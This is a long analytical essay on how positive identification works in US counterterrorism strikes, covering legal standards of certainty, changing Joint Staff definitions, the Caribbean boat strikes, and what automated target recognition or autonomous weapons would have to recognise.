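# Positive Identification in Counterterrorism Strikes and the Delegation of Strike Decisions to Machines

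## How a counterterrorism strike is decided and where automation enters

A counterterrorism strike is a military attack, usually from the air, on members of a non-state armed group or on the group's vehicles, weapons and stores. Before ordering a strike, a commander must establish that the person or object to be attacked is a lawful military target, a step armed forces call positive identification, or PID. People used to do all of this work, with the help of cameras and intercepted calls. Software now does part of it, and some weapons can select a target after launch without further human command.

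The United States has used counterterrorism strikes for more than twenty years and has released much of its procedure for them, with long passages blacked out. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) lists strikes in December 2025 on two Islamic State sites in Nigeria, and continuing operations against the Islamic State and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria. It also lists attacks in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific on drug-trafficking groups that Washington had designated as terrorist organisations, a much broader use of the word "counterterrorism" than in the past.

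### The legal terms

The law of armed conflict sets the outer limits on a strike. Cherry and Johnson, both officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, give the standard account in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require a commander to take the practicable steps to spare civilians: checking that the target is military, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

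A civilian who directly participates in hostilities, for example by planting a roadside bomb, loses legal protection from attack while the participation lasts. Selling bread to the bomber does not count as direct participation. The United States also claims the right to attack members of an enemy armed group because of their membership, whatever they are doing at the time. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) accordingly treated membership of a warring party and direct participation as separate grounds for making a person a target. The evidence for the two differs considerably, because an act of participation can be over in an hour while membership may last for years.

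### One strike from start to finish

In this invented case, Haddan builds bombs for an armed group that the United States is fighting. He lives in a walled house at the edge of a market town, in a country where no American army is deployed. He drives a blue pickup, which his cousin sometimes borrows. A family with children lives next door.

The case begins with a nomination. Intelligence analysts collect what they have on Haddan in a target folder. According to Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, such folders hold intelligence reports, modelling and simulation, and officials also file requests for more intelligence and for legal opinions. Under the 2013 procedures, the target's profile also had to note gaps in the intelligence and reports that contradicted each other. A senior commander or the head of an agency, rather than the analysts, decides whether to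 put the name forward.

Legal and policy approval comes next, and the seniority of the official who must approve Haddan's name has changed with each administration. Under the process described in the Department of Defense's *Report on Process for Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations* (2014), a regional commander sent the proposal to the Joint Staff. The department's lawyers reviewed its legality, the policy office reviewed the policy questions, and the Joint Staff reviewed the operation itself. The Secretary of Defense then approved it, subject to review by committees of officials from across the government. If the department heads agreed unanimously, the operation could go ahead after the President was notified; otherwise, the President decided. President Biden's rules of October 2022, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism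 Operations*, required the President to approve each named individual.

President Trump rescinded the Biden rules on 30 January 2025 and brought back a framework from his first term, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Under it, an agency submits "operating principles" for a single target or a lasting campaign, stating the lowest level at which operations may be approved. Government lawyers and an interagency group review the package, and the President must approve it in certain cases, including when the armed group is new. Individual strikes then need no further White House approval. *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (Air Force Times, 2025) cites a defence official who said that high-ranking officers could now fire without White House approval at targets already officially designated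 as terrorists. *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* (CBS News) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive loosening executive oversight and widening the range of people whom commanders may target. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials but are consistent with the framework's text. Approving Haddan as a target would therefore have required the Secretary of Defense and a unanimous cabinet-level review in 2014, the President in 2023, and perhaps a general in 2026.

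The search begins after approval. American doctrine divides this stage into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and the steps can overlap or repeat. Cherry and Johnson describe the first steps as detecting, identifying and locating a possible target, mostly by surveillance. A commander decides which aircraft to send. Lewis and Vavrichek note in *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016) that a team of analysts and operators interprets the video, often far from the drone.

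Suppose that on the fourth morning a man comes out of the walled house and gets into the blue pickup. He may be Haddan or the cousin. The analysts and the aircrew give their judgement, and the commander responsible for the strike accepts it or asks for more. Even allies differ on when identification takes place. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy insisted that identification belongs in the "fix" step, and that it happens during execution only for "dynamic" targets, those that turn up outside the plan. For a target already planned, Cherry and Johnson treat the same steps as a way to confirm or cancel the planners' earlier decision.

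The targeting staff meanwhile estimate the harm to civilians. They use a structured model that accounts for the weapon, how it is delivered and the conditions at the time, and they must run it again when conditions change. A small missile on an empty stretch of road, for example, is less likely to kill civilians than a bomb on the house when there are children next door. The estimate informs the commander, who must decide whether the expected harm would be excessive and the strike therefore disproportionate. American policy is stricter than the law and requires near certainty that no noncombatant will be hurt.

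Then the commander decides whether to attack, and the order goes to the crew. The duty to take precautions continues after approval. If a child climbs into the pickup a minute later, the people watching have to be able to stop the attack.

After a strike, the 2013 and 2022 rules both required a preliminary report within 48 hours, and the 2013 report had to summarise the basis for concluding that the strike met the criteria. The framework now in force allows 14 days, counted from the end of an operation or of a whole campaign. The public part of its list of required contents covers the action, its success and any collateral damage, but not the basis for the identification. One item is blacked out, so that requirement may survive there. The agencies that carried out the strike report on it and must also make their own independent analysis. Counting the dead raises the identification problem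 again. Lewis and Vavrichek treat a dead person as a civilian if the identity is in doubt, and they found that official American counts of civilian deaths in Pakistan differed widely from nearly every other estimate.

### Why Haddan is harder to identify than a tank

Most of the difficulty in this case comes from Haddan's resemblance to his cousin. An observer can recognize a tank or a missile in flight by its shape and heat, and a soldier by his uniform. Knowing what the target is very nearly settles whether an enemy may attack it. When a fighter wears ordinary clothes, the attacker has to ask both whether the man in the pickup is Haddan and whether Haddan's role is as described in the folder. A better camera helps with the first question but hardly at all with the second.

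Cherry and Johnson made the same distinction for machines in 2020. They wrote that no system could yet recognise individual combatants or civilians, or tell a civilian truck from the same truck in military use. The autonomous functions then in service worked against radars, incoming shells and ships. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and their claim about recognising people is now more dated than their claim about trucks. The difference between the trucks lies in what somebody is using them for, which may not show in a picture.

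The strike on Haddan is a named-target strike, meaning the attacker knows who he is and somebody with authority has approved him as a target. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* (Blank, 2023) uses the legal scholar Nils Melzer's definition of targeted killing, which fits this case because the people killed are "individually selected persons". In a signature strike, the attacker may not know anyone's name and chooses people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to a hostile group, for instance several armed men loading crates at night at a place the group is known to use.

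The official categories do not match these two exactly. The 2013 procedures separated identified individuals from all other terrorist targets, which included car bombs and explosives stores as well as people. The 2022 memorandum required a special exception, called a "variance", for lethal force against anything other than an approved individual. The framework now in force does not require a proposal to distinguish between the two.

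In a named-target strike, a machine has to match a face, voice, vehicle or phone to one already recorded in the target's folder. In a signature strike, it has to classify people by a pattern of behavior, which is itself the evidence that they are fighters. If that pattern is unreliable, there may be no folder to check it against.

### What kinds of machine there are

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. For example, one might search days of drone video and mark every blue pickup. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, began with a similar task.

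Other machines are semi-autonomous weapons, the term in American policy for weapons that attack a target chosen by a person. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, the operator selects a truck on a screen, and after launch the missile steers itself onto that truck.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the radar. A commander chose to send it against radars in that area without choosing the specific one it hit. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can halt the attack.

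Governments do not agree on that last definition. Tan, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), still called the disagreement a critical gap. Cherry and Johnson show how much the choice of definition affects which weapons count as autonomous. Britain's 2018 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that can understand higher-level intent. A Chinese paper from the same year described such weapons as impossible to stop once started, which Cherry and Johnson read as excluding even a weapon with limited human involvement and a built-in safeguard. The American definition, which they call the most commonly cited, requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets by itself.

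In Haddan's case, decision-support software could be used at almost every stage. It could link phone records and propose his name, or draft the folder that the lawyers read. During the search it could follow the pickup through traffic, then compare the driver's build and walk at the gate of the house with earlier footage and score the match. It could also run the model of civilian harm and compare images of the road before and after the strike. A weapon that homes on a chosen target is used only in the attack, where it keeps the missile on the pickup that the crew selected.

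An autonomous weapon would change the order of events. Someone would release it over the district with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the system treats as marking a target, perhaps the pickup together with a face. The device would then search, identify and attack on its own, so people would have to decide at the moment of release what it should look for, over what area and for how long. They would also have to estimate civilian harm by then, before anyone knew whether the pickup would be on an empty road or outside a school. Cherry and Johnson expect commanders to keep the judgement of proportionality for themselves and to confine such weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas or empty desert, so a market town would be a poor place to use one.

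These categories sort machines by who selects the target, but leave open who identified it. A crew may fire an ordinary guided missile after software has found the pickup, matched the man inside and assembled the folder the crew relies on. Formally, a person chose the target, but nearly everything that person knew about it came from a machine. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, which Cherry and Johnson quote, legal duties fall on people, though a weapon may be capable of "factual determinations". Identification involves both fact and law, because the legal conclusion that the driver may be killed depends on several facts, including that this is the blue pickup from the folder. The remaining questions are which parts of the identification a machine can perform and which it can be given authority to decide.

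## What positive identification requires

How much of a positive identification (PID) a machine could perform depends on what counts as PID. The American military has defined it in two quite different ways, both times in the same instruction, a manual for estimating how many civilians an attack will hurt. PID comes first in the manual because an estimate of the harm around the wrong building is useless.

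### The definition of 2009

The Joint Staff (2009), which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reduced its method to five questions. The first was whether the attacker could positively identify the object. The others were whether civilians were within range of the weapon, how they could be spared, how many were likely to be hurt anyway, and whether that number was excessive. Positive identification meant "reasonable certainty" that a "functionally and geospatially defined object of attack" was a "legitimate military target" under the law of war and the rules of engagement in force.

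The attacker must have "reasonable certainty" that the target is a lawful one, though how much evidence this takes is disputed. An aircrew who are sure that the driver of the blue pickup is Haddan, but don't know what Haddan does, do not have PID under this definition. A crew who are sure that the driver builds bombs for the group may have it without knowing his name. Even some military lawyers criticize the phrase. *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, published by Just Security, quotes Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam's complaint that the drafters made a flexible legal standard look like a fixed quantity of proof by tying "reasonable" to "certainty".

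An "object of attack" can be a person or a thing, and the attacker has to determine which it is. If Haddan's group has packed the pickup with explosives, the pickup is a lawful target whoever owns it, and the driver's name matters much less. If Haddan only drives it to market, he is the object of attack, and the crew need to know about him.

A target is "functionally defined" when somebody has worked out what it does for the enemy. The Joint Staff was thinking mostly of buildings. Its intelligence database gives each building a code for its function, and a hospital's code puts it on the no-strike list. When an enemy stores weapons in the hospital, analysts add a second, "hostile" code and keep the first, because both are accurate. The hospital may then lose its protection if the enemy has ignored a warning. Correctly recognising a building as a hospital therefore does not settle whether anyone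 may attack it. The same applies to people. Haddan may be an electrician by trade, but his function in this sense is what he does for the group.

"Geospatially defined" means that analysts have drawn a line around the target on an image, separating it from the civilian surroundings. The 2009 rules allowed the imagery behind a harm estimate to be 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Those limits are reasonable for a barracks, but a man in a pickup leaves the outline within seconds, so a definition based on map boundaries does little to help a crew identify him.

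Finally, the target must be legitimate under both the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may start or continue fighting. Those orders can permit less than the law does. Suppose the orders for this operation allow attacks on Haddan's group but not on the smugglers who bring its explosives. A crew could correctly judge that a smuggler is participating directly in hostilities and still lack PID on him. They would have PID on the same evidence if the orders allowed attacks on smugglers.

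The Joint Staff, citing "recent operational feedback", added a note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, and it kept the claim in the later edition. Neither edition gives a count, or separates crews who hit the wrong man from crews who hit the man they intended but had misjudged his role. That breakdown would show how much help better cameras could be.

### The definition of 2015

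Six years later, the definition no longer included a legal judgement. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines PID as an identification "derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics", and drops the phrases "reasonable certainty" and "legitimate military target". The means it lists are visual recognition, electronic systems that detect a target's emissions, techniques for recognising a target that does not cooperate, friend-or-foe systems and other methods based on physics. The instructions to analysts also mention devices that collect biometric data, which the glossary leaves out.

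The attacker still has to check legality, but as a separate step. The analyst confirms that PID has taken place, outlines the target, and then confirms that the target is valid under the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If either PID or validity fails, the process stops. An attack that followed either edition would have to pass much the same tests, so the change may look minor.

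The difference matters when someone reports PID over the radio. In the 2015 sense, a crew can truthfully report it once they have recognised a vehicle, even if nobody has decided that the people inside are lawful targets. A commander who learned the 2009 sense would take the same report to mean that the legal question was settled. Such a mix-up is plausible. Just Security's essay, written after Donald Trump took office in 2017, still gives the 2009 wording as the American definition. Lawyers who argue about strikes also tend to mean the wider sense, which includes lawful status.

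The 2015 edition made three other changes that affect who is responsible. The people who estimate harm no longer establish PID, but only check that it has been established. PID must be established twice, during target development and again just before the attack. Each regional or functional command sets its own procedures and requirements for PID, so the standard can differ between commands.

Israel's wording is closer to the American text of 2009. In its account of the 2014 Gaza conflict, quoted by Just Security, Israel said that it attacked objects only with "reasonable certainty", based on reliable intelligence, that they were military objectives, and individuals only with reasonable certainty that they were members of organised armed groups or civilians directly participating in hostilities. This wording usefully specifies the facts that make a person a target, while the American text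 refers to the law of war and the rules of engagement. However, it does not address the person's location. The quoted passage is also a government's description of its own conduct in a disputed war, which is weaker evidence of practice than an instruction to staff.

### Four questions that "identified" runs together

An analyst who reports "we have identified Haddan" could be making any of four claims. The first, identity, is that the name, history and associates in the folder belong to a single real person and the analyst knows who he is. The second, status, is that this person is a lawful target. The third, the match, is that the man now under observation on the screen is the man in the folder. The fourth, location, is that the man under observation is where the missile will land.

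Each of these judgments can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose analysts have watched a man wire bombs in the yard for a month and believe he is Haddan, but he is actually another member of the group. They are still right about his status and location, and right that the man on the screen is the one they have been watching. The strike would not violate the law of war, but it may well violate American policy, because the approval named Haddan.

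Now suppose that he really is Haddan, but the "parts" he discussed on the phone were for generators. Only his status is wrong, but that means he should never have been in the folder. This mistake is the hardest to catch during the search, because his face, pickup and house all match, and each match makes the crew more confident that they have found him.

The cousin in the pickup is a failure of match. The folder may be flawless, and the crew may know to the metre where the driver is, but he is the wrong man. A failure of location occurs if Haddan leaves his phone on the kitchen table and walks to the market, and the analysts, who have the right phone and the right owner, direct the strike at the house. It also occurs if they have the right man in view but pass on coordinates that are slightly off. The Joint Staff uses a standard measure for location, "target location error", which is the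 radius of a circle that contains the target's true position 90 per cent of the time. There is no equivalent measure for error about a man's role in an armed group.

Doing PID twice helps with some of this. The earlier check deals mainly with identity and status, and analysts have weeks to work through a target folder. The later one deals mainly with match and location, which a crew may have only a minute to judge from a screen. The later check should also cover status, because status can lapse between the two. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection, even though his name, face and position haven't changed.

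In a named-target strike, the man on the screen is a lawful target only because he is the man described in the target file, so a mistake about his identity is usually also a mistake about his legal status. A signature strike avoids that particular error because there is no named person to match.

### Friend, foe and hostile intent

Soldiers also say "identified" when they mean that they have told friend from foe. A friend-or-foe system, which exists mainly to stop an army from shooting its own side, sends a coded signal to an aircraft or vehicle and waits for the right reply. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may have failed or the aircraft may be an airliner. Most of the people a counterterrorism strike endangers are on neither side. In a market town, the lack of a reply is no evidence of an enemy,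 because Haddan, the cousin and the baker all lack transponders.

The 2015 instruction uses a broader term, combat identification, for characterising detected objects accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". The detail required therefore depends on the decision. A pilot may need to know only that an aircraft is hostile, while a crew with orders to strike Haddan need to know much more.

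Recognising hostile intent means judging what somebody is about to do. American forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one, so if a man raises a rifle at a patrol, the soldiers may fire without knowing his name or whether he belongs to any group. In 2009 the Joint Staff allowed troops under fire from a building on the no-strike list to respond before anyone had moved it to the target list. PID based on membership does not depend on what the person is doing, so on the American view the crew may attack Haddan in his sleep. A commander with evidence for one justification cannot simply rely on the other, and the difference comes up again with the boats.

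### Presence and lawful status

Just Security distinguished two of the four questions when it examined press reports of the first Trump administration's rules, the framework now back in force. The reported rules explicitly required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt and reasonable certainty that the approved target was present. President Obama's rules had required near certainty of the target's presence. The reported conditions did not address the underlying decision that the individual was a terrorist target at all. Obama's presidential guidance had likewise set no standard of certainty for that decision, but the military's own rules of engagement and targeting guidance did.

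Just Security concluded that lowering the standard for presence could not, by itself, break the law of armed conflict. Suppose ten fighters are in a farmhouse, and the commander thinks the approved man is probably not among them. The law does not forbid the strike, because all ten are lawful targets. A President may relax a policy that requires the commander to be fairly sure the approved man is there, but cannot use a policy change to waive the legal requirement of certainty about status.

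This is right about the farmhouse, where everyone is a lawful target on his own account. But in Haddan's town, the man in the pickup is either Haddan or a cousin who has done nothing, so doubt about whether Haddan is present is also doubt about whether the strike would kill a civilian. The same problem arises wherever a target lives among his relatives rather than in a camp full of fighters. Just Security's point is therefore least reassuring in the places far from a battlefield for which the White House wrote these rules.

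The condition on civilian harm is also ambiguous. It could cover only bystanders, whom the attacker considers after settling who the target is. Just Security also offers a stricter reading, on which the attacker must be nearly certain that the target is not a civilian, because otherwise the attacker can't be nearly certain that the strike will kill no civilians. The policy would then require near certainty about the target's lawful status. The stricter reading is more natural, since a strike on a civilian whom the crew mistook for Haddan still kills a civilian, but Just Security left open which reading the administration meant.

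### The boats

The American strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific began in September 2025. By late June 2026, more than 60 strikes had killed more than 210 people, according to the Los Angeles Times in *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). After the strike of 30 November 2026, CBS News reported at least 246 deaths in *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*.

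After a closed Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said officials had told members of Congress that striking a boat did not require positively identifying the individuals on it. By her account, a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or one of its affiliates was enough. This is one side's report of the briefing, and it does not establish how close the connection must be.

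The military's public statements fit her account. After the November strike, Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Latin America, announced that intelligence had confirmed "the vessel's active involvement in narco-trafficking" and that the boat was on an established smuggling route. The announcement's specific claims were all about the boat. Southern Command described the six dead only as "narco-terrorists" and, as ABP Live noted in *6 Killed As US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Boat In Caribbean* (2026), did not identify those aboard or give details of the alleged drugs.

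Officials have sometimes named a group, as in October 2025, when Defense Secretary Hegseth said that intelligence had tied one boat to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that Washington has designated as terrorist. Outlook India, in *Pentagon Confirms New Strike on Alleged Drug Boat, Killing Six In Caribbean*, noted that the Pentagon had offered no independent evidence for this, and cited a *Guardian* investigation which found that the CIA supplies much of the intelligence used for targeting. Much of the evidence may therefore exist but remain classified. Without public evidence, outsiders cannot check the identifications, though this does not show that the identifications are wrong.

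Of the four questions, match and location are comparatively easy to answer for a boat at sea, because an aircraft can follow one hull across open water with little else around it. Identity isn't required, if Jacobs heard correctly, so the justification for the strike depends entirely on status. The government's argument for status has the same form as the one in the farmhouse case. If everyone aboard belongs to an enemy force, nobody needs their names. That reasoning is valid, but the government must then show that everyone aboard does belong to an enemy force. A boat's crew might include a gang member, a fisherman hired for the trip and a passenger. The military could instead treat the boat as the object of attack because the enemy uses it, but then it would have to count any civilians aboard as civilian harm. It has not done so in its announcements, which describe all the dead as terrorists.

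The White House set out its legal defence of the strikes in a notice to Congress, according to Copp's *U.S. kills 6 alleged drug smugglers in new strike off Venezuela*. It presented the strikes as self-defence and asserted that the President had determined that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict, the legal term for a war against an armed group, with the designated organisations. The Pentagon also told Congress that smugglers for these organisations were unlawful combatants, according to News Ghana's *Trump Announces Fifth Deadly Strike on Vessel Near Venezuela*. Trump has defended the campaign as a way to stop overdose deaths, which he puts at more than 300,000 a year. Copp cited the official estimate of 87,000 for the year to September 2024.

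Critics deny that there is a war. The usual test, from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, requires prolonged armed violence between a state and an organised armed group. Selling drugs that kill people is a grave crime but does not fit that test easily, and a President cannot satisfy it by designating a gang as terrorist. A *New York Times* analysis, which Semafor summarised in *US military ramps up strikes in Pacific* (2025), argued that civilian law applies, under which police who gunned down suspected dealers in the street would be committing a crime. Two lawsuits are pending, one from Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike and the other from the families of two Trinidadians who died in another. A resolution to require authorisation for the strikes failed in the Senate in October 2025 by 48 votes to 51.

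The critics have the stronger argument on the public record. If they are right that there is no war, nobody aboard can be a "legitimate military target", because that category belongs to the law of war. Even a strike crew who knew every man's name, cargo and employer could not lawfully attack anyone on that basis. If the government is right that there is a war, it must still show that the particular people aboard were members of the enemy group or were taking a direct part in hostilities, and carrying cocaine for money does not obviously meet either test.

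The campaign's first strike shows that people's status can be in dispute even when the other questions are settled. It killed nine people, and a second strike killed the two survivors. The Los Angeles Times described them as clinging to the wreckage, while a source told CBS News that they were trying to climb back onto the boat. The White House said the second strike was self-defence, meant to ensure that the boat was destroyed, and the Defense Department has maintained that the men may still have been in the fight. Some legal scholars replied that killing survivors would be illegal in a war or outside one. Nobody suggests that the strike crew had mistaken the two men for anyone else or lost track of them. The dispute was over their status, and the Joint Staff's own glossary defines the wounded and the shipwrecked as noncombatants.

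In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military had followed the Joint Targeting Cycle in these strikes. This six-phase framework runs from setting objectives to assessing the results. The office said it would not examine whether the strikes were legal. Investigators could still find out whether anyone made a positive identification and on what evidence, because the 2015 instruction requires PID during target development, one of the six phases. But if the applicable rule requires only a link between a boat and a group, the military could pass the review without having established who was aboard.

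### What a machine would have to recognise

The 2015 definition suits a machine best because identifying a target by its shape, heat, emissions or face means classifying sensor data, which recognition software routinely does. A system that labelled a vehicle as a missile launcher could perform PID in this sense and leave a person to check whether the vehicle was a valid target. The danger is that the person might hear "PID" and assume that this check had already been done.

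If the rule is that an approved individual must be present, the machine only has to match the driver to the person in the target folder, which requires no information about bombs. Matching would not protect against errors in the folder. If the folder wrongly identified a generator repairman as a bomb builder, a perfect matching system would find him as reliably as it would find a real bomb builder.

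The 2009 American wording and the Israeli wording would set software a much harder task. It would have to infer membership of an armed group from indirect signs such as calls, visits, purchases and associates, many of which would also fit a member's doctor or brother. It would then have to apply the law and the current rules of engagement to the result. Direct participation is sometimes visible, as when a man buries a bomb in a road, but on camera this can look the same as burying a pipe.

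For a strike in self-defence, the machine would have to predict whether a person is about to attack. A raised rifle is a fairly clear sign, at least in places where few people carry rifles to celebrations such as weddings. If the person has not yet acted on an intent to attack, a sensor has very little to measure.

The rule Jacobs described for the boats would be the easiest to automate, which should worry people more than it reassures them. A system could learn to recognize a fast open boat and its speed and course along a known route, and intelligence agencies could supply the link to a group from their files. That target profile would not identify anyone aboard. Fishermen also use small fast boats, and some of the survivors now suing the government are fishermen.

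If the critics are right that peacetime law applies, the machine would need a different profile. Police may generally use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life, so the machine would have to detect someone about to kill. The videos the administration has released show boats speeding, idling or floating before the explosion.

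## How certain an attacker must be

However a force defines positive identification, its crew will usually have some doubt about the target's identity, and their commander needs to know how much doubt is acceptable. Matching software makes that decision harder to put off, because it returns a score and somebody has to choose the score at which the crew may fire. No treaty sets a figure. Governments have instead described the required certainty with words such as "reasonable" and "near", and lawyers disagree about how much certainty those words require.

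### Doubt and verification in the treaties

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption about houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Under the duty to take precautions in article 57, planners must do everything feasible, meaning practicable at the time, to verify that the target is a military objective.

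Article 57 governs how hard the crew must try to verify a target, and article 50 covers what they must do if they are still in doubt. A drone crew with six hours of fuel and no troops in danger can wait for the driver to get out at the market. If he gets out with a scarf over his face, they still don't know who he is, even after some verification.

Hardly anyone reads article 50 literally, as forbidding an attack whenever the attacker has any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that armies have always attacked some targets despite doubt, and that the treaty's drafters never settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. Belgium and Britain proposed treating a person as a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. Australia proposed presuming him a civilian until someone established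 his status in another way. The delegates adopted neither proposal.

Later efforts to fill the gap have made little progress. Britain holds that only "substantial doubt" counts, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. A group of experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare defined the threshold as the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire, which is circular. There is agreement that, at a minimum, an attacker needs more than speculation that a man might be a fighter.

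Lawyers even dispute whether it matters that the delegates chose "considered" for persons but kept "presumed" for objects. Two law professors at West Point, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the choice was deliberate, and that article 50 gives soldiers a plain instruction for doubtful cases without legal burdens and rebuttals. An older commentary by participants in the conference, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, treats the two words as meaning the same. The older view fits the record slightly better, because the delegates changed the verb to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, which suggests they were concerned more with wording than with weakening the rule.

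Neither article applies to the strike on Haddan as treaty law. The United States has not joined the Protocol, which in any case covers wars between states. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, the United States does accept article 57 as part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The rule on doubt has a weaker claim to customary status. The Red Cross's study of customary law has no separate rule on doubt, though its commentary suggests that the same careful assessment "seems justified" in conflicts with armed groups. Nasu and Watts call the rule's customary status unsettled, while Schmitt and Schauss think the Pentagon was wrong to deny that status, as it did until 2023.

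### The American reversal of 2023

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is the legal guide for all the American armed forces. Voss (2023) compares its old and new wording in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*. In the 2016 edition, the department's lawyers denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, or that any rule inhibited commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. They argued, in passages that Nasu and Watts quote, that a presumption would demand more certainty than is possible in war and would reward fighters who hide among civilians.

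In July 2023 the department reversed its position and now requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective. Without information that a person is a combatant, they must treat that person as a civilian.

The practical change may be small. Voss observes that the old edition had already ruled out attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds, so the evidence needed to justify a strike looks much the same under both editions. The hope is that people who start by presuming protection will weigh doubt more carefully than people who start with no presumption. Under the revised text, a commander must have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful and exercise professional judgment that is reasonable in the circumstances. Those circumstances include the time and resources available,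 the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage of the attack. The Manual gives no weights for them. Voss reports Geoffrey Corn's worry that a reader could take the "good faith" test as purely subjective, in which case a sincere but careless commander would pass.

A new section on verification may matter more for a case like Haddan's. Its examples of feasible precautions include watching the target from the air and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, or sooner if new information arrives. Such reviews matter because a name that a general approved in March may rest on a phone call from the previous autumn. The Department of Defense also reassured commanders that the law does not stop them from acting "at the speed of relevance", in good faith and on the information they have.

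Nasu and Watts object that the presumption is now broader than the treaty's. Article 50 applies only in cases of doubt, whereas under the American text soldiers begin by treating everyone around them as civilian. A lawyer who had advised commanders under the old rule made a more practical complaint in another post in the series, *2023 DOD Manual Revision*. Doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a legal adviser must now tell a commander to presume that the target is a civilian, but cannot tell him what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. This criticism is more serious, because a commander without that standard could accept almost any degree of certainty as enough.

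### Rival readings of the standard

Lieutenant Colonel Merriam, the military lawyer who disliked the phrase "reasonable certainty", treats reasonableness as a sliding scale. He thinks it "may very well approach certainty" at a high headquarters with good intelligence and time to refine it, while a sergeant with seconds to decide needs much less certainty. Just Security extended the argument to strikes far from any battlefield, where the law itself might require something close to near certainty because officials may have weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no troops at risk. The strike on Haddan sits near the top of this scale because he will probably drive to market again tomorrow, which would give the attacker another chance.

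The scale wrongly combines how hard an attacker must look with how much doubt may remain. A shortage of time can excuse a patrol from looking longer, but it doesn't make the stranger in front of them any more likely to be a fighter. If the patrol may fire on weaker evidence, the better justification is that they are in danger. Tying the standard to available resources also creates a bad incentive, since a government could lower the certainty required of it by spending less on identifying targets. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* (2026) describes a case where this could matter. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked to keep its 16 civilian-protection staff and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification" without them. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the programme to a handful of people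 anyway. A defender of the scale could reply that staffing is a feasible precaution, but courts and investigators usually judge a strike by what the commander had available at the time.

Corn would replace the scale with stated levels of proof. He takes them from American search-and-seizure law, in which the police need more evidence the more they intrude on somebody. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, an attacker would need only reasonable suspicion, the standard for a brief police stop, to attack military personnel or equipment. Attacking an object normally in civilian use would require probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Attacking a civilian who seems to be taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the civilian is more likely than not taking part. Corn proposes something like clear and convincing proof for an unconventional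 enemy outside any area of active fighting, which would include Haddan.

With the ladder, the legal adviser would at least have an answer, but "more likely than not" is a low standard for killing a civilian. Suppose crews watch a hundred men digging beside roads, each just over 50 percent likely to be planting a bomb. The crews could attack all of them and kill nearly fifty who were laying pipe, which is very hard to reconcile with a rule that gives the person the benefit of the doubt. The ladder also requires the attacker to know what kind of target he has before he knows how much evidence he needs, and the kind of target is often in doubt when a man is wearing ordinary clothes.

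Adil Haque argues from moral philosophy for a stricter standard. He holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous one who may go on to kill. He requires at least a "reasonable belief" that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all. If the only evidence is one intercepted call about wires and timers, it might meet the first requirement but still fail the second.

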